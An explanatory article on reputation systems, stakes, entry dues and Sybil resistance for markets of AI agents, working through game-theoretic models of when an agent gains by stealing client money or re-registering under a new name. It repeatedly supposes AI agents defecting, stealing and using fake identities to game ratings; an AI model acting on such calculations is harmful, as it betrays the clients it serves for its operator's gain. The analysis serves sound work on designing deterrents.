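# Reputation systems and the value of future interaction among AI agents

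## How future dealings can make honesty pay

A reputation system collects reports on how its members have behaved and shows them to people who may deal with those members next. An eBay buyer can read what earlier buyers reported about a seller they have never met, and a seller with a long favourable history can charge more. Several groups now want to give AI agents the same kind of record. An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that pursues goals, uses tools and deals with others on someone's behalf. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) lists booking travel, negotiating contracts and managing portfolios among the tasks people already delegate to agents. Agents can also deal with one another. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes agents that hire other agents for specialised tasks or buy data and computing power. Each agent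 has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and receives its earnings.

If a client pays before the work is done, the agent can defect, taking a private gain at a counterparty's expense, by keeping the money and doing nothing. Courts deter some defection among people and firms, but a client may not know who operates an agent, and a lawsuit over a job worth a few dollars would cost more than it could recover. The prospect of future business may deter the agent instead, if there is enough of that business and cheating would put it at risk. How much is enough can be calculated, and the simplest case has two players.

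### Two agents that keep meeting

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cooperation among language models, gives each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0. Whatever the partner does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0) and lowers the partner's by 2. Two self-interested players who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated.

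Now suppose the same two agents play repeatedly. Later payoffs usually count for less. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth now, allowing for the chance that the dealings end first. If a payment next period is worth 99% of a payment today, and there is a 90% chance of a next period, then d = 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. For software that finishes a job in minutes, the delay hardly matters, so d is roughly the chance of another job.

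Suppose both agents follow a harsh rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. An agent that keeps cooperating earns

2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d).

An agent that defects today gets 3 now and 1 in every later period, which comes to

3 + d + d² + … = 3 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d). Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, so d must be at least 1/2. The threat is credible because once each agent expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone.

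The sums 2/(1 − d) and 1/(1 − d) are continuation values, meaning the discounted total of what an agent can expect to earn from its present position onward. At d = 0.9, the continuation value is 20 for an agent on good terms with its partner and 10 for one whose partner has turned against it. An agent that defects gains 1 extra today but loses 9 in future earnings, which is the difference of 10 discounted by one period.

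Future rounds no longer sustain cooperation if both agents know which round is the last. Suppose it is the tenth. Both defect in that round, whatever has happened before, because nothing follows it. Cooperating in round nine therefore cannot affect round ten, so both defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies back to round one. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this in the usual way, with a biased coin flip after each round that decides whether another follows. Having no known last round matters much more than the game's length. If the coin alone sets d at 1/2, a game lasts two rounds on average and cooperation is just sustainable, but it is not sustainable in a game that both players know will last ten rounds.

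A high enough d makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two agents that expect each other to defect will defect at any d. Experiments with human players are consistent with this. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared prisoner's dilemmas with a random end to games of fixed length and found that the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play. Dal Bó and Fréchette's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* found that where theory rules cooperation out, players cooperated less as they gained experience, until little cooperation was left. It concludes that experienced players cooperate only where theory allows it. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from many such experiments and again found that cooperation was more likely where theory allows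 it.

### Strangers who can look up a record

Most of an agent's clients in an open market will be strangers, and many will never come back. A client who never meant to return can't punish cheating by withholding future business, so someone else has to punish it.

Biologists distinguish direct reciprocity, in which partners return each other's help, from indirect reciprocity, in which individuals cooperate with those known to have cooperated with others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled indirect reciprocity with random pairs in which one player, the donor, can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. Helping raises the donor's image score by one point and refusing lowers it by one. Each player has a threshold and helps only recipients whose score reaches it. In one simulation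 of 100 players, with b = 1 and c = 0.1, each player had about 2.5 encounters in a lifetime, so almost nobody met the same partner twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player had a threshold of zero and so helped anyone whose score was not negative.

Nowak and Sigmund also ran a version in which about ten randomly chosen onlookers saw each act, instead of every player knowing every score. Cooperative strategies then made up an average of 90% of the population with 20 players, 47% with 50 and 18% with 100. So a market with thousands of agents can hardly rely on bystanders and needs a record that a stranger can look up.

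How good does the record have to be? Nowak and Sigmund answer with a simpler model, in which the record holds only a player's last act as donor. Let q be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record, and w the chance of another round. Suppose everyone else helps anyone not known to have refused. A good record lasts until the player next acts as donor, because that act overwrites it. So with probability w another round comes, and half the time the player is a recipient in it. A good record is then worth qb on average, and it survives for later use. Calling its total value v,

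v = w × ½ × (qb + v), which gives v = wqb/(2 − w).

Helping pays when v is greater than c. The longer play is likely to last, the closer v comes to qb, but it never exceeds it. Cooperation therefore requires qb > c, or

q > c/b.

The chance that a donor knows a partner's record must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma above (cost 1, benefit 2), donors must know the record more than half the time.

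Hu and colleagues state this rule as "if and only if", which is stronger than the 1998 derivation allows. Nowak and Sigmund also require the average number of rounds to exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With a cost c of 1 and a benefit b of 2, the average must exceed three rounds if everyone's record is known (q = 1), and eleven if donors know it only 60% of the time (q = 0.6). Enough players must also check records to begin with, because defectors win if the share who do is too small.

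Under image scoring, a player who refuses to help a known cheat loses a point, just as if he had refused an honest player. The economist Robert Sugden's "standing" rule removes this penalty. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing, but refusing someone who has lost it doesn't affect one's own standing. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, an in-depth comparison by Ohtsuki and Iwasa found standing rules more successful than scoring in most cases. In an agent market, an agent should likewise not lose reputation for turning down work from a known cheat.

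Records can also be wrong. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out how errors affect cooperation when everyone sees the same good-or-bad label for each player. For a good player to keep cooperating with a good partner, the expected gain in reputation must exceed the cost of cooperating, c. That gain is the increase in the chance of a good label from cooperating instead of defecting, multiplied by the long-run value of being good instead of bad. If the label depends only on the act and the recipient's own label, and donors help the good and refuse the bad, that long-run value equals the benefit of being helped, b. When a fraction μ of labels is wrong, the condition becomes (1 − 2μ)b > c. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, cooperation survives as long as fewer than a quarter of the labels are wrong.

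### What a cheat stands to lose

In these models, a bad record hurts a player because others then refuse to help. Markets have more ways to penalize cheating, and it helps to distinguish them because they fail for different reasons.

Reputation is a record or score of past conduct that others use to decide whether and how to deal with an agent. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, distinguish two uses for it. The first is to signal ability. If one web service runs on better hardware than another and each treats all its requests alike, past ratings help a client choose between them. The second is to sanction providers who decide afresh each time how much effort to make. Their example is a barber who gets paid for the shave anyway and would save time by doing it badly. He takes care if bad reports would lose him enough later customers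 to outweigh the time saved. Deterrence depends on this second use, because an agent that simply lacks ability cannot improve its work to protect its rating.

An agent's standing in a market is a status, earned by conduct, that determines whether it may take part and in which roles. An example that Hu and colleagues take from Uber shows how standing differs from reputation. When a low rating puts individual passengers off a driver, the driver has lost reputation. If the rating falls below a threshold set by the company, Uber can remove the driver from the platform. The driver has then lost standing, and with it access to all passengers, including those who don't read ratings. Loss of standing can exclude an agent completely, but only if someone controls entry to the market.

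A stake is money or tokens that an agent locks up and can lose for misconduct. Slashing means taking all or part of the stake once someone has established the misconduct. A stake can deter misconduct even by an agent with no future business, but honest agents also bear the cost of locking up the money.

### The deterrence condition

In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the theory, Wolitzky (2022) emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on how people interact, what they know and which rewards and punishments are feasible. When one agent is deciding whether to cheat on one job, a single inequality covers most of these factors.

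Let G be how much more the agent gains on a job by cheating than by working honestly. Let p be the chance of detection, S the stake and d the discount factor. V_good is the agent's continuation value from the next period onward if its reputation is intact, and V_after is the same value if it has been caught.

An honest agent gets its fee today and d × V_good from the future. A cheat gets the fee plus G today. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and it still has d × V_good ahead of it. With probability p it loses S and has only d × V_after to look forward to. Honesty is at least as good when the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

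G ≤ p[S + d(V_good − V_after)].

To determine whether stealing benefits an agent, it is enough to check a single theft. An agent that gets away with one is in the same position as before and faces the same choice again, so if one theft does not benefit it, a series of thefts will not either.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the special case with certain detection and no stake. There G is 1, V_good is 2/(1 − d) and V_after is 1/(1 − d), so the condition becomes 1 ≤ d/(1 − d), which is again d ≥ 1/2. Reputation and standing both deter cheating by widening the gap between V_good and V_after. A bad record lowers V_after to the extent that later clients react to it, and expulsion lowers it to whatever the operator can earn elsewhere. Gatta and colleagues weigh the same quantities for AI agents. They count two ways of carrying on after a theft, either under the old name with a damaged record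 or under a new name, which is an identity reset. The easier it is to carry on, the higher V_after is and the weaker the deterrent.

These gains and losses belong to the operator, who collects the fees and would normally put up the stake. They predict an agent's behavior only to the extent that its choices follow the operator's interest.

### An agent that earns 6 and could steal 70

Suppose an agent does one job per period for a fee of 6. On each job, it could steal 70 of the client's money instead of earning the fee, so G = 70 − 6 = 64. Assume for now that clients always detect theft, that there is no stake, and that a caught agent never works again, so V_after = 0.

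With its good name, the agent is worth 6/(1 − d) to its operator. At d = 0.9 that is 60, and a theft would destroy future fees worth 0.9 × 60 = 54. That is less than the 64 the agent would gain by stealing, so it cheats. At d = 0.95 the agent is worth 120 and the lost fees would be 0.95 × 120 = 114, so it stays honest. The break-even point is d = 64/70, or about 0.914. For the lost fees to outweigh one theft, the agent has to expect the equivalent of about eleven more jobs at a fee of 6 each. It expects nine at d = 0.9 and nineteen at d = 0.95.

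This agent's fees and spotless record would look the same to a client in both cases. The cases differ in d, which depends on the operator's plans and on how long demand will last, and a client can't observe either very well.

At d = 0.9, a stake of 10 exactly closes the gap, since 10 + 54 = 64. Detection matters far more. If clients detect only half of all thefts, the condition becomes 64 ≤ ½(S + 54), so the stake must be at least 74, which is more than the agent could steal. The table gives the smallest sufficient stake for other values.

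| Chance of detection | Stake needed at d = 0.9 | Stake needed at d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 17.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 14 |
| 0.25 | 202 | 142 |
| 0.1 | 586 | 526 |

The future fees are worth a fixed 54 or 114, but the required total is 64/p, which grows without limit as p falls. When nine in ten thefts go unnoticed, even the more patient agent needs a stake of more than seven times the sum it could steal. Few operators would lock up that much for a job that pays 6, so working to catch more thefts seems more practical than raising stakes.

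Even when a theft is detected, later clients may not act on it. Suppose d = 0.95 and clients detect every theft, but half of all later clients never check records. A caught agent then keeps half its business, so V_after is 60 instead of 0. The theft costs the agent only 0.95 × 60 = 57, so it cheats. This is the acquaintance problem of Nowak and Sigmund. With these numbers, a little over 56% of clients would have to check the record to deter the theft. The penalty from losing a stake does not depend on whether later clients check records.

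The chance of detection depends in turn on whether clients tell the truth about what happened. Jurca and Faltings propose a procedure in which the provider may admit a failure after each job and reimburse the client. The system records the client's report only if the provider claims good service. If the two accounts contradict each other, one side is lying, so the provider receives a negative report and the client pays a small fine. Honesty on both sides is one stable outcome, because an unhappy client can leave and take future business elsewhere, but it is not the only one. The fine makes clients reluctant to complain, and a client with no good alternative may tolerate an occasional bad job, which a provider can exploit. Jurca and Faltings show that two things limit unreported cheating. Clients with better alternatives tolerate less of it, and a client can gain by becoming known as someone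 who always complains when there is cause.

The last-round problem returns if an operator knows when it will shut an agent down. On the final job, V_good and V_after are both zero, so cheating pays 70 and honest work pays 6, however long the agent's good record is. Clients who also know the date will refuse that job, which makes the job before it the last one, and so on back to the first. If detection is certain, a stake of 64 keeps the final job honest and prevents this unravelling, provided the operator cannot withdraw the money before the client has checked the work.

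## Cheap new identities and the dues newcomers pay

An operator whose agent has lost its reputation by stealing may be able to register a new one within minutes. V_after, the value of carrying on after a theft, is then whatever a newcomer can earn. If clients trust newcomers as readily as agents with long clean records, V_after equals V_good and the operator loses no future business by stealing. Clients can restore the deterrent by treating newcomers worse, but this also penalizes honest beginners, because clients can't tell them from returning thieves. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much cooperation survives under these conditions.

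### The dues-paying equilibrium

In their model, M players meet in random pairs each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 and the partner gets −1. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of new ones arrive. A player therefore stays for 1/α periods on average, and the chance of still being there next period, 1 − α, serves as the discount factor. Everyone can see each name's history, but any player can take a new name for free and become indistinguishable from a real newcomer.

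If names were permanent, players could sustain full cooperation with a mild rule under which they cooperate with everyone except a veteran who broke the rule in the last period. This rule fails when players can change names freely, because a defector can return as a newcomer and everyone will cooperate with them. Under a harsher rule, everyone defects forever once anyone has defected. A defector can't avoid this punishment by changing names, but a single mistake ends all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that players do the opposite of what they intend with a small probability ε. The average payoff under the harsh rule then falls to zero.

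A more robust convention makes newcomers pay dues. Veterans cooperate with each other, as do newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates, but the veteran may defect. A public random draw each period determines whether veterans collect these dues, which happens with probability q. A newcomer who follows the convention becomes a veteran in the next period. If a player breaks it, others always defect against the old name, so the player does better to take a new one and pay dues again.

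The dues need only be large enough to make defection unprofitable. Suppose mistakes are negligible and the population is large. Defecting gains a veteran 1 today. With probability 1 − α the player is still there next period, now as a newcomer. If veterans are collecting dues, meeting one costs the player 2 (a payoff of −1 instead of 1). Meeting another newcomer costs 1, because a veteran would have collected dues from that newcomer. Veterans make up a fraction 1 − α of the population, so the gain and the expected loss balance when

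1 = (1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α], which gives q = 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)].

Each act of dues collection moves payoff from newcomer to veteran but destroys 1 unit in total. The chance that a given player is a veteran facing a newcomer is α(1 − α), so the average payoff per period is

1 − α(1 − α)q = 1 − α/(2 − α).

If players stay ten periods on average (α = 0.1), veterans collect dues about 58% of the time and the average payoff is 0.947. If players stay a hundred periods on average, the average payoff rises to 0.995. In both cases, each player loses about half a unit over a lifetime.

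Friedman and Resnick prove that no convention does noticeably better than one that imposes dues on newcomers. For any α below 0.3 and any target payoff above 1 − α/(2 − α), no equilibrium reaches the target if mistakes are rare enough and the population is still large enough that the expected number of mistakes per period exceeds a certain constant. The proof relies on the fact that veterans must expect higher payoffs than newcomers in any equilibrium, since otherwise somebody would defect and return under a new name. Having veterans exploit newcomers creates that gap with the fewest defections. Varying the dues with the number of recent defections hardly helps, because one more defection barely changes the total in a large population.

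Some equilibria do slightly better than the dues-paying baseline, although Hu and colleagues summarise the theorem as ruling this out. For example, veterans could waive dues after any period without a mistake, but such periods almost never occur in a large population. Hu and colleagues also write that cheap identity "breaks the loop" on which reputation depends, but in Friedman and Resnick's game it lowers the payoff by about 5% at α = 0.1. Small dues are enough in that game because a player gains only as much from defecting as from one period of mutual cooperation. The result would change if defecting gained the player more.

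### Seventeen unpaid jobs

The agent in the earlier example earns 6 per job and could steal 70. Theft is always detected, and the agent has posted no stake. Suppose clients make every newcomer do n unpaid jobs before paying the normal fee. The agent must not hold client money during those jobs, because a newcomer has no record to protect and would steal the 70.

A veteran is worth 6/(1 − d) to its operator. A newcomer is worth dⁿ times that, since the same income starts n periods later. A thief who re-enters next period loses the difference, so the dues deter theft when

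64 ≤ d × [6/(1 − d)] × (1 − dⁿ).

At d = 0.95 the right-hand side is 114 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). It must reach 64, and sixteen unpaid jobs bring it to 63.8 and seventeen to 66.3, so seventeen are enough. At d = 0.9 it is 54 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which never reaches 64, so the operator would work off its dues, steal, and start again. Longer dues would make the thefts less frequent, but stealing would still be more profitable than honesty.

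| Discount factor | Unpaid jobs needed | Worth of a newcomer without dues | Worth with dues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no number is enough | 60 | – |
| 0.92 | 32 | 75 | 5.2 |
| 0.95 | 17 | 120 | 50.2 |
| 0.99 | 12 | 600 | 531.8 |

Every honest newcomer pays the same dues. At d = 0.95, an operator who would never steal loses 69.8 of the 120 its agent would otherwise be worth. At d = 0.92, almost none of that value is left, and an operator with even modest set-up costs would stay out. If clients detect only half of all thefts, the required loss doubles to 128, which is more than the 114 at stake at d = 0.95, so dues stop working there too.

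Newcomers' dues don't have to be free work. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who hold back goods until a new buyer's check clears, and card traders who expect the partner without a reputation to send first. They also conclude that starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is less efficient than transferring value from newcomers to veterans. Unpaid jobs are closer to such a transfer, because the client still gets the work. Requiring them harms the market mainly by keeping honest operators away.

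### Entry fees and one name per person

An entry fee imposes the same penalty in cash. At d = 0.95, a fee of 67.4 deters a thief who would have to pay it again one period later (0.95 × 67.4 = 64). An operator who enters, steals once and never comes back would still make a profit of 2.6, so the market would do better to charge 70. Friedman and Resnick compare fees with a forfeitable bond, called a stake here. An honest operator eventually gets a stake back, unlike a fee, but a stake requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

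Distributing the collected fees among the members would compensate honest ones on average. But it would also encourage people to stay just to collect, and those who expect to leave soon would not recover what they paid. Without redistribution, a single fee has to suit both rich and poor. Friedman and Resnick illustrate this with α = 0.1 and two groups, a wealthy one that minds losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as a poor one. The fee must be about 111 to deter the wealthy group from defecting for a gain of 1. The poor group can expect to gain at most 10 from taking part, so it stays away.

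Their preferred remedy is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, which an intermediary issues to each person at most once per arena, such as a single marketplace. Members cooperate with holders of these identifiers and defect against everyone else, so using one amounts to a promise not to change names. Members can then cooperate fully again, apart from mistakes, and nobody has to pay dues.

Blind signatures let the intermediary certify an identifier without learning whose it is. Friedman and Resnick explain this cryptographic method with an analogy to envelopes and carbon paper. A person writes her chosen identifier on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter, which she can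 take out and show to anyone. The intermediary could still guess her identifier by noticing which new one appears just after she applies, unless she waits a random time before using it.

This moves the problem to the real-name check. Friedman and Resnick concede that one person might borrow other people's identities, though they expect most people to refuse to lend them. Ford and Strauss would enforce a limit of one pseudonym per person by having everyone collect theirs in person at a "pseudonym party". For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the operator, since software is easy to copy, but one operator may control several companies. If the limit held, the thief would again lose all its future fees if caught, and at d = 0.95 clients could stop requiring the unpaid jobs.

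### Many names at once

An operator can also use many names at once, which is called a Sybil attack. Fifty agents under one operator could hire one another, leave glowing reviews and appear to be fifty satisfied clients. Douceur analysed this attack for peer-to-peer networks in *The Sybil Attack*. Such a network might store copies of a file on several machines for safety, but the copies offer no protection if one party controls all the machines under different names.

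Douceur asks how a computer could establish, using only messages, that two strangers are different parties. Without a trusted authority, the only direct proof is for the two to do something at the same time that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. But a party with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest permitted member can solve a thousand puzzles in that time and pass for a thousand members. If the tests take place at different times, even a weak party can pass each one in turn and claim any number of identities.

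Vouching doesn't solve this either. If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it, an attacker who already has q false members can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concludes that, without a central authority, only unrealistic conditions would prevent Sybil attacks. All members would need nearly equal resources, everybody would have to test everybody at the same moment, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of bad members in the whole system. The authority can be implicit, as in some of the networks he discusses, which relied on internet addresses allocated by a central body.

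If false members are unavoidable, a scoring rule might still make them useless. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, represent a community as a network whose links record how much each member trusts the others. A reputation function uses this network to give everyone a score. They prove that no symmetric function is Sybil-proof. Traupman explains that "symmetric" means relabelling the members leaves the scores unchanged. A member's score can then depend only on the pattern of links around it, not on who the members are. Hu and colleagues add the qualifier "nontrivial", which matters because a function that gives all members the same score is immune to Sybils but provides no information about them.

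A simple attack shows why a symmetric reputation function cannot resist false identities. The attacker creates one false identity for every real member and duplicates the real members' trust links among the false ones. The network now consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give the false copy of the most trusted member the same score as the original.

An asymmetric function can avoid this by starting from a particular member, such as the client who wants the score. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which functions based on paths and flows through the network are Sybil-proof. In the flow version, an agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the client through the network's links. Suppose the only links from honest members to an attacker have capacities 2 and 1. None of the false identities the attacker creates behind those links can score more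 than 3, however many there are and however highly they rate one another. The fake half of the copied network scores zero because no honest member links to it.

Each of a hundred false identities could still score 3 separately, so a client who judges them one at a time may suffer a hundred thefts. After each loss, clients would need to reduce the links that led them to the cheat. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, with a worst-case loss per user that does not grow with the size of the community. Personal scores also put beginners at a disadvantage, because an honest agent that nobody yet trusts scores zero for every client and has to earn its first link, which is another form of dues. A market that uses personal scores also has no single public rating to display.

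Stakes do not remove the problem, because an operator can split its money among several identities. Chitra, Penna and Schneider (2025), in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, study blockchain validators, which help confirm transactions, when they take on duties for other services. In one kind of attack the operator keeps some of its identities out of the misconduct, and in another several of them attack together. Chitra and colleagues prove that no slashing rule, which confiscates stake as a penalty for misconduct, can prevent both.

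### Names for sale

An operator leaving the market might sell its agent's good name, which could help with the last-round problem. At d = 0.95, the operator will do its final job honestly if it can sell the name one period later for at least 67.4, because 6 + 0.95 × 67.4 matches the 70 it could steal. If newcomers must do seventeen unpaid jobs as dues, an honest buyer with the same discount factor would pay up to 69.8, the difference between the 120 an established identity is worth and the 50.2 a new one is worth. The sale price can therefore be just high enough to keep the seller honest. Without dues, a buyer would have no reason to pay for an established name.

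Two models by the economist Steven Tadelis support this incentive. In *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (2001), owners change but the names they sell remain in use, and the prospect of a private sale gives owners a reason to behave well until they leave. *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (2001) finds that the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure.

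When names can be sold, dishonest operators may buy good ones. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is their name, with clients who cannot see when a name changes hands. Names then always trade, and there is no equilibrium in which only good firms buy good names. The firms in this model differ in skill and do not choose whether to cheat, but a good name can also go to a buyer who plans to steal. An operator that cares only about today could use our agent's name to steal 70 at once, so it would pay up to 70 for the name, 0.2 more than the honest buyer would.

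Clients can then learn from a clean record what someone did under that name, but less about what its present owner will do. Friedman and Resnick read Tadelis's result as weakening this signal without destroying it. If every transfer were public, clients could protect themselves by ignoring anything that happened before it. But then no buyer would pay for the old record, and the departing owner would again have nothing to lose on the last job. Markets built on ERC-8004, an open registry for AI agents, face this choice because each identity in the registry is a transferable token.

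Other economists doubt that trade in names is worth having. Filipovich (2000) examined several economies with a finite number of generations and found that selling names did not improve the quality buyers got and could lower it. Marvel and Ye (2008) find in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and the Value of Reputation* that owners of successful names receive the full value when they sell but earn smaller premiums for good work while active. Since later payments count for less, everyone ends up worse off. They also find that the trade typically reduces entry, and that banning it raises welfare where entry is expensive.

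## A model in which a good reputation can make cheating more tempting

In the examples so far, the agent could steal 70 regardless of its reputation. Real clients are more likely to give a large job to an agent with a long record of good reviews, so a better reputation gives the agent more to steal as well as more to lose. Gatta and colleagues built a model to find out which grows faster. With some of their numbers, the amount the agent can steal grows faster, and the agents with the best reputations gain most by cheating. They mainly apply the model to agents that find work through ERC-8004, but it fits any market where reputation attracts business and names are easy to replace.

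### Score, maturity and the work they attract

Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe an agent's reputation. The score F is an average of its ratings that gives recent ratings more weight. The maturity M measures how much recent activity the score is based on, so an agent with three perfect reviews has a high F and a low M. Together they determine v(F, M), the volume of client business the agent handles in a period. The numerical examples use v = √(F × M), so an agent gets no business if either F or M is zero.

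The agent chooses a quality of work q between 0 and 1, and clients give it a rating of √q. Its score F then moves a fraction λ of the way towards that rating. Its maturity M moves a fraction ρ of the way towards √M, so it keeps rising towards 1 for as long as the agent uses the same name. Take an agent with F = 0.9 and M = 0.25 in a market where λ and ρ are both 0.1. It handles a volume of 0.474. If it works at quality 0.49, clients rate it 0.7 and its score falls to 0.88, but its maturity rises to 0.275. Its volume in the next period rises to 0.492 despite the mediocre rating.

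An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of volume and pays for the quality it provides. An agent that cheats takes a share θ of the volume instead. The baseline values are f = 0.06 and θ = 0.7. If a volume of 1 represents 100 of clients' money, the best possible agent earns 6 in fees when honest but could steal 70.

The market can also demand a stake equal to a fraction k of the volume, which the agent loses if it cheats. Locking up the stake costs the operator an amount a per unit per period, because the operator could have used the money elsewhere. After a theft, the operator pays a fixed re-entry cost r (0.05 in the baseline) and starts again under a new name with F and M both at 0.01. A newcomer therefore handles a volume of 0.01, a hundredth of what the best agent handles.

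### Stealing now or working on

Let V(F, M) be the agent's continuation value at a given score and maturity, counting the current period, and let β be the discount factor (d in the earlier examples). Each period the operator compares two totals:

stealing: (θ − k)v − r + β × V(restart)

working: (f − ak)v + the highest value, over all choices of q, of [β × V(next) − cost of q]

V(restart) is the value of being a newcomer, and V(next) is the value of the score and maturity that honest work leads to. V(F, M) is the larger of the two totals. This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position in terms of the values of the positions that can follow it.

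V appears on both sides of the equation, so Gatta and colleagues solve for it by repeated guessing. They first set V to zero everywhere, then calculate both totals, take the larger one as the new V, and repeat. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most β, so the guesses converge on a single answer. Gatta and colleagues also prove that a better score or a more mature record never lowers V, and that a higher stake requirement never raises it.

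Subtracting the value of working from the value of stealing gives what they call the temptation function:

(θ − k − f)v − r + akv + β × V(restart) − the highest value of [β × V(next) − cost of q].

The agent steals when this is positive. The first term is today's gain from theft, net of the lost stake and forgone fee. The re-entry cost r makes stealing less attractive, while the lock-up cost akv makes it more attractive, because only the honest agent bears it in the model. The remaining two terms compare the thief's future as a newcomer with the future of an agent that kept its name.

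This is the deterrence condition from the first section with certain detection, except that the gain from cheating, (θ − f)v, now rises with reputation. V(next) also rises with reputation, but V(restart) is the same for every thief, whatever its previous reputation. A better reputation therefore makes an agent more inclined to steal if (θ − f)v grows faster than V(next), and less inclined if it grows more slowly.

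### Who is tempted when reputations change slowly

The last term is hard to calculate in general because it covers the agent's whole future. It is simple if reputations change so slowly that they are practically fixed. An honest agent then handles the same volume every period and is worth (f − ak)v/(1 − β). A thief gets (θ − k)v today, plus or minus amounts that do not depend on v.

One more unit of volume therefore adds θ − k to the value of stealing and (f − ak)/(1 − β) to the value of honesty. The difference between them, multiplied by 1 − β, is

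(θ − k)(1 − β) − f + ak.

If this is positive, temptation rises with reputation, and if it is negative, temptation falls.

With no stake and β = 0.9, it comes to 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.06 = +0.01. For each unit of volume, an agent can steal 0.7 now or earn fees worth 0.6 over its whole life. The only deterrent is the fixed cost of theft, which is the re-entry cost of 0.05 minus the 0.0054 the thief recovers from its future as an honest newcomer, or 0.0446. Stealing therefore pays when 0.1v is more than 0.0446, which means when the volume v is above 0.446. An agent with a volume of 0.2 would make 0.12 by honest work and 0.095 by stealing. An agent with a volume of 1 would make 0.6 by honest work and 0.655 by stealing.

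If agents must also post a stake of 20% of volume, with a lock-up cost of 0.02 per unit staked, the test gives 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.06 + 0.004 = −0.006. Each unit of volume is then worth 0.5 to a thief and 0.56 to an honest agent, so a better reputation strengthens the incentive to be honest. The re-entry cost deters agents with little business, so nobody steals.

That last step depends on the re-entry cost. If re-entry were free, a newcomer would do better to steal in every period than to work. Stealing in every period would be worth 0.045 to a thief who restarts next period. Stealing would then be the better choice for every agent with a volume below 0.75. These agents have weak reputations and too little future income to protect. For all four combinations at β = 0.9, the table gives the share of all possible pairs of F and M at which stealing is the better choice.

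| Stake | Re-entry cost | Test | Who steals | Share of possible reputations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | +0.01 | agents with v above 0.446 | 48% |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.006 | nobody | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.006 | agents with v below 0.75 | 89% |
| 0 | 0 | +0.01 | everybody | 100% |

Without a stake, the effect of reputation on temptation changes sign at β = 1 − f/θ, or 0.914, the same break-even point as in the example with fixed loot. Temptation rises with reputation only if the operator expects less than the equivalent of θ/f periods of business, including the current one. With the baseline numbers, that threshold is about twelve periods, which many agents would easily exceed. The danger is greatest for agents that hold large sums and charge low fees. For an agent that moves clients' money for a fee of 0.1%, the threshold is 700 periods.

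The proof shows that the test works if reputations change slowly enough, but not how slowly they must change, so Gatta and colleagues checked numerically. With λ and ρ at 0.001, the boundary between honest agents and cheats is almost exactly where the formula puts it. When they raised both to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2, the boundary moved further from that position each time. Temptation also began to rise with reputation in some places and fall in others. Their more general theorem does not need slow updating, but it assumes that volume never responds too steeply to reputation, and the square-root formula in their own examples breaks that assumption near zero.

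### How an agent comes to be tempted

The share of possible reputations at which stealing pays can differ from the share of agents that will steal, because agents may never reach some of those reputations. When an agent's score hardly moves, the agent gains almost nothing by working well. In the limiting case on which the test is based, an honest agent's best choice is to do work of zero quality, so "honest" means only that it doesn't steal clients' money.

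In a rough calculation with β = 0.9, no stake and λ = 0.001, an honest agent improves its work until the extra cost outweighs the extra future fees. At the baseline cost of quality, its score settles at about 0.12. Even with a fully mature record, it handles a volume of 0.34, below the 0.446 at which stealing becomes profitable. The cost of quality would have to be less than a sixth of the baseline for the agent to reach that volume by improving its work.

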